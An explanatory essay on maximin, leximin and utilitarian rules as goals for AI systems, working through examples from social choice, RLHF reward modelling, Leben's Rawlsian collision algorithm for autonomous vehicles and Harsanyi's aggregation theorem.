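# Maximizing the worst-off person's utility as a goal for AI systems

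## What it means to maximize the worst-off person's utility

Maximizing the worst-off person's utility is a rule for choosing between actions that affect several people. An AI system that followed it would identify the people its actions could affect, estimate how good each outcome would be for each of them, and choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. The rule is usually called maximin, short for "maximize the minimum". It comes from welfare economics and the political philosophy of John Rawls, and researchers have since tried it in planning software for vehicles and in training language models.

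A system that serves more than one person can't simply do what people want when they want different things. Maximizing the worst-off person's utility is one rule for deciding what it should do instead. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divided the task of aligning AI with human values into a technical part (how to encode values in a machine) and a normative part (which values to encode), and argued that no technical method removes the need to choose values. If a system learns its values from human behavior, somebody still has to decide whose behavior it learns from.

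Somebody also has to decide how to combine wishes that conflict, and sensible methods can produce different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three methods pick three different winners from the same 23 voters' rankings of three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, Z wins with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff first eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X, so the method discards the narrowest of these majorities (X over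 Y) and Y wins.

### Utility, the stakeholder list and the rules

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person. Depending on the author, it can represent how strongly the person prefers the outcome, how well their life goes in it (their welfare), or how much of some resource they end up with. The example below uses welfare. The stakeholder list consists of the people whose utilities count under a given rule. Conitzer and colleagues use a similar term, "stakeholder population", for the people an AI system will affect and whose preferences it would ideally reflect.

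A social welfare function is a formula that uses everyone's utilities to rank outcomes. The utilitarian sum rule ranks outcomes by total utility, while maximin ranks them by the lowest utility alone. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, sets out a refinement of maximin that he calls leximin. It first compares the worst-off person in each outcome. If those two people are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and it treats two outcomes as equally good only when they match at every rank. Because leximin compares people by rank, the worst-off person in one outcome may be a different person from the worst-off in the other.

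Suppose that an AI system can do nothing or carry out one of three plans, and that its choice affects Ann, Ben and Cal.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum | Lowest utility | Gains over doing nothing | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 2 | 9 | 12 | 23 | 2 | 0, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Plan C | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

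The sum rule picks plan B. Its total is eight points higher than the total for doing nothing, and none of those points go to Ann. The rule would pick plan B even if the plan lowered Ann's utility from 2 to 0, because the total would then be 21, which is still higher than plan C's.

Maximin ranks plan B last because Ann has a utility of 2 under it and 3 under plan A or plan C. No gain for Cal, however large, could change that. But maximin also ranks plans A and C equally, even though plan C makes Ben better off and nobody worse off. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utility, which is 5 under plan A and 6 under plan C, so it ranks plan C first.

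### Levels and gains

The rules so far apply to levels of utility, meaning how well off people end up, but they can also apply to changes in utility. Measuring gains and losses requires a baseline outcome, and the most common choice is what happens if the AI does nothing. A person's gain is their utility under an action minus their utility at the baseline.

Maximin on gains ranks all four options equally, because under each one at least one person gains nothing and nobody loses, making the lowest gain 0. Leximin on gains breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest gain, which is 4 under plan B, 1 under plan C and 0 under the other two options, so it selects plan B. Leximin on levels selected plan C, so switching from levels to gains changes the choice to a plan that leaves Ann, the worst-off of the three, no better off.

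The acceptable set is the collection of actions under which no listed person falls below the baseline, and here it includes all four options. Under the requirement that no one lose, Ann could object to a plan that made her worse off, but she has no claim to be made better off. Maximin on levels gives her that claim but removes Ben's protection against loss. Suppose a fifth option leaves Ann at 4, Ben at 4 and Cal at 8. Its lowest utility is 4, higher than in any row of the table, so maximin on levels chooses it. But Ben drops from 5 to 4, so the option is outside the acceptable set, and maximin on gains ranks it below doing nothing. Because "help the worst-off" and "let no one lose" can conflict, a designer who wants both has to say which takes priority.

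The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose plan C describes an existing service that the AI would replace. Relative to that baseline, doing nothing leaves Ann and Ben each a point worse off, plan A leaves Ben a point worse off, and plan B leaves Ann a point worse off, so only plan C remains acceptable. Changing the baseline doesn't affect how the sum rule ranks the options, because it subtracts the same total from each.

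*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures each person's gain from a model relative to a coin toss between two options. The gain is the difference in utility between the options for that person, multiplied by the amount by which the model's probability of choosing the first exceeds one half. If Ann values the first option four points above the second and the model picks it 75 percent of the time, her gain is 1. Because the paper then takes a weighted sum of everyone's gains, the coin-toss baseline doesn't affect which model comes out best. It could affect the result under maximin on gains, which picks the model whose smallest individual gain is largest.

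The rules also differ in what they assume about the numbers. Maximin on levels assumes that Ann at 2 is worse off than Ben at 5, while the sum rule assumes that a point for Ann is worth as much as a point for Cal. Both assumptions are interpersonal comparisons, the first of how well off people are and the second of how much they gain. Checking whether an action is in the acceptable set requires no interpersonal comparison, since it compares each person only with their own baseline.

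### A list of people and a list of hypotheses

The maximin formula takes the lowest number on a list, whatever the numbers represent. In Ann, Ben and Cal's case, each number is one person's utility. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also applies the rule to people, to write one statement for a group whose members hold different opinions. It scores a statement for each member by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model given that member's opinion, and judges the statement by its worst score. Utility here means fit with an opinion, which is much narrower than welfare.

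*minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the same formula to a list of possible utility functions. (Its "minimax" is called maximin here.) The designers of an AI do not know the right utility function but believe that it is in some set, and they want a system that does little damage whichever one is right. They set every function in the set to 0 if the AI shuts down immediately. The AI then maximizes the lowest expected utility across the functions, so it acts only if none of them gives a lower expected utility than shutdown.

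An example in the post shows how much the two uses differ. An AI has two candidate functions and must choose among three outcomes. One outcome scores 5 on the first function and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 on both. Without further evidence, an AI using maximin chooses the compromise. Now suppose the AI can make an observation that points to the correct function 75 percent of the time. If it then chooses the outcome that scores 5 on the indicated function, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct. This is better than 3, so following the observation is the better policy under maximin.

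The improvement disappears if the same numbers are the utilities of two people, because there is no "correct" person to identify from the observation. If the AI chooses the outcome that gives the first person 5, the second person gets 0, however much the AI has learned about the first. When the list holds guesses about what one person wants, at most one of them is right, and a low score on a wrong guess hurts nobody. Designers can delete a guess once there is enough evidence against it, but deleting a person from the list only stops the system from counting the harm to that person.

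A defense of maximin as caution under uncertainty therefore does not carry over to conflicts between people, where the facts may be clear. But one difficulty appears in both settings. According to the post, if the set contains a utility function and its exact opposite, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. Similarly, adding a person to the list can reduce the number of acceptable options but never increase it.

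The minimum can also be taken over things other than people. Conitzer and colleagues consider treating ethical principles as the "voters" who rank an AI system's outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers that people prefer as often as possible to those of the strongest rival model. This is also maximin, but the minimum is taken over rival models, so the least satisfied person gets no special priority.

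### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many language models learn how to answer partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers, and use many such choices to train a reward model, a learned function that gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a gap of one point means about 73 percent for the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, its version before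 this last step, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard enough to raise its scores will exploit its errors. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

These steps implicitly include a rule for combining people's preferences. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the fitting procedure has to resolve disagreements among the people who compared the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that it does so by the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain the result as follows: with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

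If the four options in the table are treated as answers, and Ann, Ben and Cal each compare every pair, with a tie counting as half a win, plan B wins 6.5 of its 9 comparisons, plan C 5.5, plan A 4 and doing nothing 2. An idealized reward model would therefore score plan B highest, as the sum rule does, but unlike the sum rule it doesn't use the size of anyone's gain. If plan B raised Ben and Cal by only a hundredth of a point each, its score would be the same as long as they still ranked it first.

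Not knowing how strongly people prefer one answer to another is a particular obstacle for rules that favor the worse-off. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sum rule ranks them equally, while maximin ranks the first higher. With only one comparison per person, developers cannot tell which answer an egalitarian rule should choose, because a 50–50 result could come from a population that is indifferent throughout or from one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions, so the obstacle is the kind of data developers collect. Developers can also change what they train for. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a separate reward model to each group of people and trained for the group with the lowest score.

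### Who defends which rule

Rawls is the philosopher most closely associated with priority for the worst-off. He defended it by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. As Sen points out, though, Rawls measured advantage by "social primary goods" such as income and liberties, not by utility. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximizing the sum of everyone's utility, arguing that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between equally urgent needs. Derek Parfit described a position between the two, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

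## The case for putting the worst-off person first

The moral case for maximin begins with the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. Someone who has a painful operation to live longer bears the pain but also gets the benefit. If a plan takes two points of utility from Ann and gives Ben and Cal four each, the total rises by six, but no one experiences the total, and Ann only loses. Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person, who can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

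That argument counts against the sum rule but does not yet support maximin. Defenders of maximin add that a policy should be justifiable to each person it affects, including whoever fares worst under it. A designer who used maximin could tell the worst-off person that under every other option somebody would have been at least as badly off. In the earlier example, a designer who chose plan B could not tell Ann this, because nobody under plan A is as badly off as she is under plan B.

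Justifying a policy to everyone also requires a baseline. Otsuka (2025) discusses Rawls's choice of equal division in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. On this view, better-off people may have more than an equal share, provided the arrangement also benefits those with least. Rawls did not want to measure advantage from the present distribution of property, since much of it results from luck. His objection would also apply to an AI system that used the existing state of the world as its baseline.

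Averaging also lets small gains to a majority outweigh a large loss to a minority. Suppose that 90 of an app's 100 users read the screen and ten rely on software that reads it aloud, and let utility stand for how well a layout serves each user. A dense layout is worth 8 to the ninety and 1 to the ten, and a plain one is worth 7 and 6. The averages are 7.3 and 6.9, so averaging picks the dense layout. It would pick the plain one if people who rely on the software made up more than a sixth of all users, so how the system treats them depends on how many others share their need. Maximin picks the plain layout whatever the size of the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for cases like this.

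### From an equity condition to leximin

Economists have also reached leximin by writing down conditions that a ranking of outcomes ought to satisfy and working out which rankings satisfy all of them. Anonymity requires that it not matter who has which utility, so 3, 5 and 8 for Ann, Ben and Cal is as good as 8, 5 and 3. The Pareto condition requires that one outcome rank above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Almost every rule in this field satisfies both conditions, including the sum rule.

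Leximin differs from the sum rule in satisfying an equity condition that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976, following a related proposal by Sen. If two outcomes differ only for Ann and Ben, and Ann is worse off than Ben in both, Hammond's condition ranks the outcome that is better for Ann at least as high as the other, however much Ben loses. In symbols, if Ann's utility rises from *a* to *a′* while Ben's falls from *b* to *b′*, and *a* < *a′* < *b′* < *b*, the change doesn't make things worse. For example, moving Ann from 2 to 2.4 and Ben from 9 to 5 doesn't make things worse, although Ann gains 0.4 and Ben loses 4.

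Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies all of these conditions and a few technical ones. The technical conditions require the ranking to compare every pair of outcomes without producing cycles, to work for any utilities people might have, and to rank two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two.

Plans A and B from the earlier example show how the proof works. Plan B gives Ann, Ben and Cal 2, 9 and 12. An outcome of 2.4, 5 and 12 is at least as good under the equity condition, because Ann gains and Ben, though he loses, is still better off than she is. Applying the same condition to Ann and Cal shows that 2.8, 5 and 8 is at least as good as 2.4, 5 and 12. Plan A gives them 3, 5 and 8, which is better for Ann than 2.8, 5 and 8 and worse for nobody, so it ranks higher under the Pareto condition. Plan A therefore ranks above plan B, as it does under leximin. If the worst-off person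 differs between the two outcomes, the economist can use anonymity to rearrange the names first.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers gave a different derivation in 1977. They allowed comparisons of people's utility levels but not of their gains, and required that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. With anonymity and the Pareto condition, this leaves only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which gives priority to the best-off. A very weak equity requirement then rules out leximax. Leximin is therefore hard to avoid for anyone who accepts comparisons of levels but not of gains, though accepting both allows other rules.

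The strength of the first proof depends on the equity condition, which already contains most of the conclusion because it ignores how much Ben loses. The Pigou–Dalton principle, a weaker and more popular condition, approves only transfers in which the worse-off person gains as much as the better-off person loses, and many rules besides leximin satisfy it. The proof also shows that accepting a claim about two people commits someone to claims about large groups. It divided Ann's one-point gain into pieces to justify two separate four-point losses, and it could divide the same gain into a million pieces to justify a million losses.

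### Leben's algorithm for autonomous vehicles

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turned maximin into a procedure for a self-driving car that cannot avoid putting somebody at risk. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) revised the procedure and extended it to other machines. Like Rawls, Leben defended maximin by arguing that people would choose it if they did not know which position they would occupy.

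The car first identifies everyone it could harm. It may use physical facts that bear on survival, such as a person's age and size and whether they are inside a vehicle, but not their race, religion or occupation. It then lists the available manoeuvres and estimates each person's probability of surviving each one. In the book, this estimate depends on the speed and angle of the impact and on how much protection the person has, and Leben suggests fitting it to records of past crashes. These probabilities serve as the utilities, and the car applies maximin to them. If there is a tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the rest, and if none are left, it chooses at random.

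The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), which summarizes the 2017 paper, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians who have stepped into the road. Everyone starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. If the car slows down, it will still hit the pedestrians, and if it swerves, it will hit a wall.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest probability | Expected deaths |
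|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The car slows down and hits the pedestrians because their 0.05 chance of survival is higher than the 0.01 chance the worst-off person would have if it swerved. If the two numbers were exchanged, the car would swerve. A difference of four percentage points decides which people the car puts in danger, while a rule that minimized expected deaths would make it swerve in both cases.

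If the two probabilities are equal, the choice depends on the tie-break rule, which Leben later changed. His earlier version set aside every copy of the tied value. In the book he tests it on a trolley case in which five people lose 99 points each if the car does nothing, and one person loses 99 points if it intervenes. Setting aside all the losses leaves only zeros, so the car chooses at random between one victim and five. Leben rejected this version because it doesn't rank 1, 2 and 2 above 1, 1 and 2. The book instead uses leximin, which sets aside one copy at a time. In the trolley case, the second-lowest value is a loss of 99 if the car does nothing and no loss if it intervenes, so the car spares the five.

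Leben takes the number of victims into account only when the lowest survival probabilities are exactly equal, which will rarely happen when they are estimated to several decimal places.

The book also applies the rule to gains. In one example, one person has a health score of 90 out of 100 and five others each have 5. One action would bring everyone to 30, and another would bring the first person to 99 and the others to 10. Maximin on levels favors the first action, since 30 is higher than 10. Leben picks the second, because the first takes 60 points from the healthy person and the second gives everyone at least 5. He confines the argument to goods such as health and opportunity, and doesn't count wealth beyond essential resources. Even so, his choice leaves five people in very poor health so that one person in excellent health loses nothing. An argument about the claims of the worst-off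 cannot support that choice. It also uses the existing distribution as the baseline, while Rawls used an equal division.

Leben's own defense of the rule is that morality developed to get self-interested individuals to cooperate, and that a moral theory should do this whenever cooperation would benefit them all. He imagines a game in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 1,000 and the other gets 0. Under the sum rule, the player should exploit the other, while under maximin both should cooperate. This is a fair objection to the sum rule, but it doesn't single out maximin, because a rule that only required both players to get more than 1 would also lead to cooperation.

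### Ten people or one

Keeling (2017) rejected Leben's proposal in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, partly because the car would distribute probabilities of survival rather than survival itself. Survival is a primary good in Rawls's sense, something people need whatever else they want, but a probability of survival is not obviously one. The people in Leben's imagined choice are choosing between gambles.

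A choice between two manoeuvres shows why putting the worst-off person first matters. One gives ten people a 0.90 chance of survival each and an eleventh person a 0.10 chance. The other gives all eleven a 0.11 chance.

| Manoeuvre | Ten people | Eleventh person | Lowest probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 9.8 |

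Maximin picks the second. About eight more people die on average, and in return one person's chance of survival rises by one percentage point.

The verdict changes if utility measures whether each person is alive or dead after the crash, rather than their chance of survival. Somebody dies in about 97 percent of cases under the first manoeuvre and in practically every case under the second, so the worst-off person is almost always dead either way. Leximin then compares the next worst-off people in turn, and it selects the first manoeuvre because that usually leaves about nine survivors, while the second leaves one. Keeling makes the related point that, with complete information, leximin saves the larger number when the choice is between one person and many. Leben's result therefore comes from applying the rule to chances, and he needs a reason for doing so.

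Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a standard axiom of rational choice under risk. It implies that someone who ranks death below losing a finger, and losing a finger below escaping unhurt, would accept some small enough risk of death to save the finger. People accept such risks whenever they drive to work to earn money. Someone who judged gambles by their worst possible outcome could never accept one, because the worst outcome is death however small the risk.

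The eleven-person case follows from Hammond's equity condition, so it isn't specific to Leben's version either. Starting from the first manoeuvre, we can lower one of the ten from 0.90 to 0.11 while raising the eleventh person by 0.0009. One person loses 79 percentage points and the other gains 0.09, but the condition permits the change because the eleventh person is still the worse off of the two. Repeating this for the other nine leaves the eleventh person at 0.109 and everyone else at 0.11. A last small improvement for the eleventh person then produces the second manoeuvre.

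It is hard to see how a designer could justify such a step to the person who loses by it. This is a problem for the argument that a policy should be justifiable to each person, because the policy must then be justifiable to each of the ten as well. Any one of them can object that they would lose far more than the eleventh person would under the other manoeuvre, without adding anyone else's loss to their own. Being worse off strengthens the eleventh person's claim, but it would have to outweigh a difference of 79 to 1 in what is at stake.

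According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben answers the charge that his results are counterintuitive by pointing out that any moral rule has such results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but it doesn't make all of them equally bad. He also holds that people choosing a rule from a fair starting point should not know how many people are in each position, so they couldn't calculate that the second manoeuvre kills eight more. This reply depends on whether a fair starting point should exclude that knowledge.

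He could also apply maximin to gains, but this reply works only when the person in most danger was already in danger before the car did anything. If all eleven people began with a 0.99 chance, the largest loss is 0.89 under the first manoeuvre and 0.88 under the second, so the rule still picks the second. If the eleventh person's chance was already 0.10, the first manoeuvre leaves it unchanged and lowers the others' chances by 0.09 each, while the second lowers the others' chances by 0.88 each, so the rule picks the first.

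Rounding may be the most practical fix. A car is unlikely to be able to estimate anyone's chance of survival to within one percentage point. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.10 and 0.11 tie, so leximin compares the next-lowest values and selects the first manoeuvre, because 0.9 is higher than 0.1. The problem reappears when two close values round to different tenths, as 0.14 and 0.16 do.

Leben stresses that such dilemmas will be rare, and that a rule for evaluating collisions will mostly make small differences to how a car steers, repeated over millions of trips. He predicts that a utilitarian rule would lead to fewer collisions overall and that his own might lead to fewer fatal ones, and he proposes simulations to test these predictions. The eleven-person case shows that his rule can also increase deaths, so its overall effect would depend on which situations cars encounter.

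Because the rule protects whoever is least likely to survive, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet. One objection is that this is unfair and gives people a reason to ride without helmets. Leben again replies that such dilemmas are rare. Ordinary crashes are far more common, so he thinks it would be absurd to give up a helmet for this reason, and he is surely right. He also argues that the rule isn't unfair, because the car isn't aiming at anybody, but the rider who bought the helmet may not be satisfied with that answer.

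Leben also considers multiplying each probability by the healthy years a person has left, so that the car would favor the young. If maximin compares levels, this can have the opposite effect. Suppose the car can give one of two people a 0.9 chance of survival and the other 0.1, and that the younger has 30 years left and the older 5. Saving the younger produces scores of 27 and 0.5, and saving the older produces 3 and 4.5. Maximin saves the older person, whose few remaining years make their score low. The weighting favors the younger person only if maximin compares gains or losses. Measured from a 0.99 chance for each, the larger loss is 4.45 if the car saves the younger person and 26.7 if it saves the older, so maximin saves the younger.

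### What Rawls meant the principle to govern

Leben acknowledges that he is using a theory of political institutions to guide individual decisions. Rawls's own version of priority for the worst-off is the difference principle, which requires that inequalities be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society (quoted in Freeman 2024, *A Response*). Rawls ranks this principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would not give up either to raise the incomes of the poorest.

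The principle applies to what Rawls called the basic structure of society. The Prindle Institute (2026), in a discussion of fairness in algorithms, lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, the legal forms of property, the economic system and the family. Rawls's followers disagree about where the basic structure ends. Freeman reports that they debate whether the principle should shape private law, and that David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana extend it to property, contracts and even compensation for injuries. But even when the principle shapes the law of injuries, it governs general rules that people can know in advance, rather than individual decisions such as a driver's choice of whom to hit.

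The principle also applies to primary goods, not utility. Economists usually know it as a maximin ranking of ways to allocate resources (Mongin and Pivato, 2021, *Rawls’s difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*). That may be stricter than Rawls intended. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst-off. Suppose the group has four members, and one policy gives them 1, 3, 3 and 3 while another gives each of them 2. Rawls's principle on this reading favors the first policy, which has the higher total, while maximin favors the second, which has the higher minimum. But the same paper shows that several plausible definitions of the group lead to something close to leximin if the ranking must have no cycles, so the two principles are closer in theory than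 this example suggests.

A designer therefore can't cite Rawls to justify using maximin in a car or a chatbot. The strongest candidate for a Rawlsian AI system would be one that set taxes and benefits for a whole country, because it would be part of the basic structure. For other systems, designers have to defend maximin with the arguments about separate lives and justification to each person, or with Hammond's conditions.

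### When many systems each follow the rule

There is also a practical reason for Rawls's restriction to institutions. People's lives depend on many decisions, and raising the minimum in each one may not raise it overall. Suppose that two agencies each use an AI system to award grants to Ann and Ben, and that utility equals money in thousands of dollars. The first system can give Ann 1 and Ben 9, or give each of them 2. The second can give Ann 9 and Ben 1, or give each of them 2. Under maximin, both systems choose the equal split, so Ann and Ben end up with 4 each. If both systems had chosen the unequal split, Ann and Ben would have had 10 each.

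Paseau and Saunders (2015) point out in *Fairness and Aggregation* that unfair distributions can cancel out, and that distributions that are fair separately can be unfair together. Ulrik Franke wrote an article about this gap in Rawlsian approaches to algorithms. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, agrees that applying the difference principle locally does not ensure fairness across society. The sum rule avoids this problem when utilities add up across decisions, because choosing the largest total in each decision produces the largest total overall. Requiring that nobody lose also avoids it, because if no decision makes Ann worse off, all of them together don't either.

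Having each system consider what people receive from all sources would correct one common error, since the person with the least in one system's records may be comfortably off overall. But it wouldn't solve the problem of the grants. If the first system expects the second to give 2 and 2, then giving Ann 1 and Ben 9 would leave Ann with 3 in total, while giving 2 and 2 would leave both with 4. So it gives 2 and 2, and the second system reasons the same way. They reach 10 and 10 only if they coordinate.

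A system that makes many decisions can coordinate them, provided it adds up what happens to each person over time. Leben instead takes the lowest payoff at each step in a sequence of actions and compares sequences by the lowest of these, so a sequence with minima of 4, 7 and 5 beats one with 5, −33 and 15. This rule forbids a serious harm now for the sake of a larger benefit later, even when both fall on the same person. The argument from separate lives doesn't support this prohibition, because it starts from the observation that a patient can reasonably accept a painful operation for a later benefit.

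For a fleet of cars, the alternative is to apply maximin once, to the choice of a driving policy. Suppose the eleven-person dilemma recurs and every road user is equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions. Always taking the first manoeuvre gives each of them a 0.83 chance of surviving the dilemma, and always taking the second gives each a 0.11 chance. Since each policy gives everyone the same chance, the worst-off road user does better under the first, even though maximin rejects that manoeuvre when applied to each crash separately. Applying maximin to the policy and to each crash would give the same answer more often if the same people were always in the exposed position, as cyclists might be.

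## The case for total welfare or for limited priority

The best-known formal argument for adding up people's utilities starts from how people should choose under risk. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that anyone who accepts three premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. None of the premises is about totals, so a defender of maximin has to say which one is false.

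### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The premises concern lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking of lotteries, which for an AI system is the designer's ranking, also has this form.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. A stronger version adds that if a lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody, it is better for the group.

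Utility here measures preference under risk. If Ann's worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, an outcome has utility 0.6 when she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 percent chance of her best outcome and a 40 percent chance of her worst. The most disputed assumption behind expected utility is the independence axiom, which requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery.

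Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses only two people and a coin. Let V(a, b) be the group's score for an outcome in which Ann gets utility a and Ben gets b, with V(0, 0) set at 0. In a joint toss, heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In a split toss, heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b. In either toss, Ann has an even chance of a and Ben has an even chance of b, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. The two tosses therefore have equal expected scores: ½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Doubling both sides gives V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

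Each of these parts is proportional to the person's utility. For Ann, getting a for certain is as good as getting 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Ben gets 0 either way, so the group is also indifferent, and V(a, 0) equals a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the group's score is a weighted sum of a and b. The argument works because the Pareto premise treats benefits that arrive together as equivalent to those that arrive separately with the same chances, so the group's score can't give any weight to how Ann's position compares with Ben's.

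The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi noted that his original premises allow negative weights, though the stronger Pareto condition rules them out. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), if people's utilities over a set of options are diverse enough, every expected-utility ranking of those options matches some weighted sum of the utilities. A designer who could pick any weights, including negative ones, could then justify any plan. Equal weights also require anonymity, which here assumes that levels of welfare can be compared between people. Harsanyi also reached the equal-weight formula by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

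*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum. Disagreement about facts is a bigger problem for the theorem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to combining objectives, notes that it requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 percent and Ben thinks it is 10 percent. Both would accept a bet on rain that gives the winner one point of utility and takes two from the loser, even though their total utility falls by one whether or not it rains. An AI system that serves people with different beliefs can't respect every such agreement and also maximize the sum.

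### Which premise maximin gives up

Maximin conflicts with the theorem in one of two ways, depending on how it handles risk. The two coin tosses illustrate this when a and b both equal 1.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Average of the lowest utilities | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Split toss | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0 | ½ |

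A designer can find the lowest utility in each outcome and average these minimums across outcomes. This method ranks the joint toss higher, although neither Ann nor Ben prefers it, so it violates the Pareto premise.

The designer can instead calculate each person's expected utility first and then take the lowest. The tosses now tie, as the Pareto premise requires. But the split toss scores ½, while each of its two outcomes scores 0 because somebody gets nothing. The rule therefore ranks the lottery strictly above both of its outcomes. No expected-utility ranking can do this, since the value of a lottery is an average of the values of its outcomes, and an average can't be higher than all the values it averages. So this version of maximin doesn't maximize the expected value of any single utility function over outcomes. It violates the second premise, specifically the independence axiom.

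Leben's car applies maximin to chances of survival, so it too violates independence. Training that gives each answer one score and maximizes the expected score satisfies independence, so randomizing between two answers never does better than choosing the higher-scoring one. A system that gives different groups a fair chance of getting the answer they want needs more than one score per answer.

### Diamond's coin toss

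Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's paper in a comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. He argued that fairness may require preferring a lottery to both of its outcomes in a choice between people, even though that preference looks like a mistake in one person's choices. Epstein and Segal (1992) describe his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to one of them outright or toss a coin. Under the independence axiom, the options are equally good because either way one person gets the good and the other doesn't. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

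After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because a lot guards against "partiality and oppression".

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth already distribute talents and circumstances by lottery, and he saw no reason why an official's coin toss should be fairer. He also observed that few people would want the state to redistribute genes at random. Epstein and Segal respond that a toss is called for only when the claims are still equal, and that an earlier lottery may have settled them. This also answers the worry that someone who values the toss would have to toss again after seeing the result, because the loser has had a fair chance and the winner now has the better claim.

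That answer creates a problem for anyone who also wants to help the worse-off. In one of their examples, two people can share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Tossing a coin for the health and splitting the money gives each person an expected utility of 7, while tossing for the health and giving the loser all the money gives each 6.5. Maximin on expected utilities therefore favors the split. But once Ann has won the toss, the split leaves her at 12 and Ben at 2, while giving Ben all the money would leave them at 10 and 3. A system that reapplied maximin at this point would abandon its plan and give Ben all the money. To keep to the plan, it has to take into account the good chance Ben had before the toss, and leave him at 2 when he could have had 3.

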